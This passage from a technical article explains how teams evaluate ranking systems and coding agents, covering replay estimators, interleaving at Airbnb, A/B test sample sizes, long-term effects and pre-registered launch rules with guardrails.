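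Agents that work on long tasks make this method much slower. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that one end-to-end run of a coding agent can take hours and yields very little information. If the run fails, the team can't tell from the score which component was at fault and has to run more experiments to find out. They want benchmarks that also score components separately, much as programmers test single functions before testing a whole program.

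The objection is right about diagnosis, which is why the substitution tests described earlier are needed, but it doesn't justify launching on component scores. The paper's own figures are a good argument against doing so. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform at a computer's command line, Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 58.0% and 79.8% of tasks in nine different harnesses (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its actions). Different organisations built these agents and may have used different settings, so the harness might not explain the whole gap. But a team that chose its model by a score for the model alone would miss this 22-point difference. Gorinova and colleagues themselves propose using slow results, such as customers' feedback and the share of code changes that people accept, to work out which fast checks to trust.

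An end-to-end score can be wrong. Many coding benchmarks check an agent's work with tests written for one particular solution. Of the code changes that one such benchmark counted as successful, 7.8% failed tests written by the project's developers. In real projects, people accepted 35% to 64% of agents' proposed changes, while the best benchmark scores were above 70%. The tasks and agents differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. A team should still check by hand a sample of the results its grader passed.

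### Replaying logged traffic

Replay brings in real users' behaviour without exposing anyone to the new system. As in the experiments at Bing and Pinterest, the old system must have made some choices at random and recorded the probability of each. The team keeps the requests where the random choice matches the new system's and takes a weighted average of users' responses:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_j m_j r_j/\pi_j}{\sum_j m_j/\pi_j}$$

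Here $r_j$ is the user's response to request $j$, $\pi_j$ is the recorded probability of the choice, and $m_j$ is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Dividing by $\pi_j$ gives rare choices more weight, because the log contains too few of them.

Matches become scarce when a system makes many choices at once. If the logged and new systems agree on each of ten positions half the time, independently of the other positions, their whole lists match for only one request in 1,024. The team can count partial matches, which keeps more data but can bias the estimate.

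Netflix has checked a measure of this kind against A/B tests. The people who put together rows of titles for its homepage want to know how much engagement each row adds. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, estimate this from logged random choices. They multiply the probability that a row is eligible to appear by the engagement Netflix would lose, on pages where it is eligible, if other rows took its place. They compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows and measured the lost engagement. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results (R² = 0.82).

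That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.98, so the measure is probably good, even with only 11 tests. But Guo and colleagues tried several estimators before choosing one, and if they compared them on these same tests, the correlation is slightly overstated. R² shows only whether the estimates rose and fell with the true effects, not whether they were the right size. This evidence is enough for deciding which rows to keep, but it is weaker support for using replay to choose between two ranking models, because the tests measured the value of rows, not the quality of a ranker.

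### Interleaving

Amazon's comparison of 114 pairs of ranking models relied on interleaving, which merges the results of two rankers so that the same person chooses between them without knowing it. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb does this. Every search runs through the entire search system twice, once with each ranker. A coin flip decides which ranker goes first, and the system then takes the next unused listing from each. If the two listings differ, they appear one after the other as a competing pair. If they are the same, the listing appears once and counts for neither ranker.

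Suppose the old ranker returns a, b, c, d, e and the new one returns b, c, a, f, g, and the old one goes first. The user sees a, b, c, d, f. Listings a and d are credited to the old ranker, b and f to the new one, and c to neither. If the user books f, the new ranker wins the pair of d and f. Airbnb determines which ranker won more pairs for each user, then compares how many users preferred each ranker.

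If the rankers were equally good, those users should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 users to 40 would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so it isn't quite convincing, but a split of 120 to 80 is. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) applies this test to every pair of five recommenders on an academic search site. Because that makes ten comparisons, it requires stronger evidence for each. It counts a win for each list shown, whereas Airbnb counts users. Counting lists makes the results look more certain than they are if a few people account for many of the lists.

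Interleaving is sensitive because it compares rankers within one person, so it doesn't matter that some people book and most don't. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. In one trial, a deliberately bad ranker moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to give a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic.

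For 29 rankers that went through both tests, interleaving and the A/B test gave results in the same direction 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.8). Noise in the A/B results probably lowered the correlation, but some of the disagreement was real. For one new ranker, which reordered listings to serve a second goal besides bookings, interleaving showed a significant loss of bookings while the A/B test showed no change. Zhang and colleagues explain that the old ranker's listings looked more attractive beside the new ranker's, whereas users who saw only the new list had nothing to compare it with. Interleaving is therefore a poor test for a re-ranker that improves variety or balances several goals. It also can't measure a difference in speed, since every user waits for both rankers.

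Airbnb also uses a method that leaves the lists intact. Each user sees one ranker's results, while the system computes the other's in the background and records where it would have put the listing the user booked. Across 30 rankers, the method's main score had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results, and the method needed about a fifteenth of the traffic of A/B tests. It gave misleading results when one ranker made much better use of a person's recent clicks, because that ranker could then benefit from clicks on the other ranker's results, which is another form of the contamination that pooled training data causes. Airbnb uses both methods to choose which rankers to A/B test.

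### How many users an A/B test needs

An A/B test measures the real product with real users, but it needs a lot of them. For an outcome that occurs with probability $p$, the number of users needed in each group to detect an absolute change of $d$ is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 16 is a rounded value of $2\times(1.96+0.84)^2$. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. If 5% of visitors book and the team wants to detect a 1% relative increase, $d$ is 0.0005 and

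$$n\approx\frac{16\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.0005^2}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

in each group. Halving the effect multiplies this by four.

Component changes are especially hard to detect this way, because users for whom the old and new models agree add noise without showing any effect. *Learning to Match* explains how Booking.com leaves those users out. The site runs both models for each user and includes the user in the experiment only if the models would lead to different treatments. A coin flip then decides which model's output the user gets.

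Suppose the models disagree for 10% of users, who book at the same 5% rate as everyone else. The whole increase of 0.0005 must come from these users, so their booking rate must rise by 0.005. The formula then gives about 30,000 affected users in each group, which requires about 300,000 users in each group overall, a tenth of the original number. In general, if a share $f$ of users is affected and their booking rate is typical, the test needs $f$ times as many users as the original test. If the affected users book at a 10% rate instead, the test needs about 58,000 affected users in each group.

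Before reporting the result, the team has to convert it to the effect on the whole business. A 10% increase among a tenth of users is a 1% increase overall.

Running both models for everybody has a drawback, which is that it slows down the page for both groups equally. The comparison therefore hides any harm from a slower new model. When Booking.com adds a feature that depends on a new model, it uses three groups to separate the feature from the delay:

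| Group | Runs the new model | Users see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No | No |
| V1 | Yes | No |
| V2 | Yes | Yes |

The difference between V2 and V1 is the effect of the change alone. The difference between V1 and the base group is the effect of the delay, and the difference between V2 and the base group is roughly the effect of launching. The blog post *150 successful machine learning models* describes the same extra control for models that affect only some users. When a new model replaces an old one, the relevant delay is the new model's delay minus the old one's, since the launched system will run only one of them.

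A delay affects every user, so the smaller sample doesn't help with this part of the test. The 0.5% loss of conversions in Booking.com's slowdown experiment would cancel half of the 1% gain in the example. Detecting a loss that small takes about 12 million users in each group. Most teams would do better to measure the delay itself, which needs very little traffic, and estimate the lost bookings from an earlier slowdown experiment.

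### When an A/B test picks the worse system

The A/B test, which teams usually treat as the final authority, did worse than an offline estimate in a simulation from *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026). The simulation ran 10,000 trials of two fairly similar algorithms, A and B, where B was better. Choosing the algorithm with the higher average in the A/B test was wrong in 27.49% of trials. Estimating both algorithms' results from A's data alone, with weights like those used in replay, was wrong in 9.05%.

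The offline estimates were individually less precise, but their errors tended to go in the same direction because they came from the same data. This matters because the variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\text{Var}(\hat V_A)+\text{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B)$$

In an A/B test the groups are separate, so the last term is zero. If each group's average has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. Two offline estimates with a variance of 2 each and a correlation of 0.9 give a difference with a variance of only 0.4. Booking.com's design similarly gains precision by removing noise from cases where the two systems behave alike.

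Konishi and colleagues have shown that a team shouldn't choose the algorithm with the higher average when its A/B test is far too small. If the wrong algorithm comes out ahead 27% of the time, the true difference must be only about 0.6 standard errors. In a test with 80% power, the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, and the worse version would come out ahead about 3 times in 1,000, so the result gives little reason to distrust adequately powered tests. Many teams do run tests that are too small, and the paper offers them an estimator that compares each of the two algorithms with an imaginary one halfway between them, so that each comparison uses shared data. On video recommendation data, it matched the error rates of existing methods with half as many users. But it needs algorithms that choose partly at random, with known probabilities, and many production rankers don't choose that way.

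### Effects that take months to appear

A correct A/B result can still be misleading if users react slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The companies typically run experiments for between three days and three months, but they care about results over a quarter or a year.

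The experts mostly agreed that a short-term gain rarely becomes a long-term loss. When Netflix looked back at 200 tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. This is reassuring, but two months isn't very long, and agreement comes easily if many of the tests show no effect at either point. The known reversals took longer, and they have something in common:

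| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals for a group of users | Activity rose within a month | Activity was lower after two years |

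All three changed the quality of what people saw. Bing found something similar when it deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually came back less often. A team whose end-to-end objective was searches per user could have mistaken that extra effort for success. The experts also said reversals are more common in pricing and in games that charge aggressively.

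Even if a gain lasts, its size can change a lot. At Pinterest, an experiment with notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. So an early result usually has the right sign, but a forecast of annual revenue based on it may be unreliable.

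A metric can also leave out users who have left. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, and still produce less value than the old version. Suppose each group has 1,000 users who each spend 10 dollars a month, and the new version drives away 50 of its users. Spending per active user is still 10 dollars, but that group now brings in 9,500 dollars a month instead of 10,000. Dividing by all 1,000 original users would reveal the loss.

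Some companies predict long-term results from a combination of early signals. Sigerson and colleagues report that such predictions often do no better than the early effect on the long-term metric, and are much harder to explain. Learning to make these predictions from ordinary usage data is risky, because people with more free time both click more and stay longer, even if the clicks don't make them stay. A long-running holdout avoids this problem, but if it withholds six months of launches from the same users, it measures all the launches together and can't identify which one did harm. It makes sense to run a separate long test for each change to content quality, advertising or price, and to rely on an ordinary A/B test for most other changes.

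### Writing the launch rule

A team should write its launch rule before the test starts. Otherwise, if it tracks ten metrics, at least one will probably go up, and someone can use that one to justify launching.

The job site Indeed needed such a rule because some of its teams judged new models by prediction error and others by product results such as job applications. *Indeed's Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, an engineering post from November 2025, recommends launching models that improve product metrics, with prediction error as a guardrail that must not get worse. The post explains why a better model may not improve product results. Ranking combines several models' predictions into one score, and business rules then adjust the bids. When a model's score only decides whether a match passes a threshold, better predictions far from that threshold change nothing. A combined score can also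 measure the wrong outcome. Indeed once ranked its emails inviting people to apply by the expected number of positive responses to applications, although the product's aim was hires.

The post gives arguments and examples but no experimental results, and its guardrail on prediction error could block good launches. For instance, Taobao's new pre-ranker raised sales even though its AUC on shown items fell. The guardrail makes most sense where a later component multiplies the prediction by a price. Elsewhere, the component metric works better as a filter before the A/B test, with a limit loose enough to block only broken models. After the test, the metric can help explain the result.

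A rule for a new search ranker might look like this:

| Role | Metric | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the test | nDCG on stored searches | No more than 2% below the current ranker |
| Primary outcome | Bookings per user | Whole 95% interval above zero |
| Guardrail for the advertising team | Advertising revenue per user | Whole interval above −0.5% |
| Guardrail for speed | Page loading time | Whole interval below +20 milliseconds |
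| Diagnostics | Recall, AUC, calibration | None |

A change passes the guardrails only if there is evidence that it is safe. If the interval for advertising revenue runs from −1.0% to +0.8%, the drop isn't significant, but the change still fails because it could be reducing revenue by 1%. An interval from −0.4% to +0.6% passes. This is a non-inferiority test. The advertising team should help set the limit because it will bear the loss, as Wolt's advertising team did when the new restaurant ranker reduced advertising revenue.

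*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics (2024)* sets out the same kind of rule for companies with several success metrics. At least one success metric must be significantly better, and every guardrail must be significantly non-inferior. If any of several metrics can justify a launch, a false positive is more likely, so each metric needs a stricter test. Extra guardrails make it more likely that a good change is blocked by chance. With one primary outcome and four guardrails, each with 80% power and independent of the others, a good change passes all five tests only 33% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 80%, each test needs about 96% power, which takes roughly 75% more users. A team should therefore reserve guardrails for harms that would stop a launch, and only monitor everything else.

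The best primary outcome may rarely move enough to measure. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, used past experiments at the video platform ShareChat to look for more sensitive substitutes. For each metric, they counted how often it missed an effect and how often it moved significantly in the wrong direction. Daily users, users who engaged with something and time spent never moved significantly in the wrong direction. Accepting a significant change in any of the three, corrected for multiple comparisons, cut missed effects by 35% compared with using daily users alone. However, they had to assume that some inconclusive experiments had real effects because those experiments tested large changes. Metrics that were reliable in past experiments could also move in the wrong direction for a new kind of change, such as one that makes people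 spend longer because they can't find what they want.

Some launches don't need to improve the outcome. If a new retriever costs half as much to run, the team can require that bookings fall by no more than an agreed amount, and count the saving as the benefit. The same rule suits a replacement for a component that nobody can maintain any longer. The team must choose this rule before the test, because otherwise it could justify any ranker that fails to raise bookings by calling it an efficiency project afterwards.
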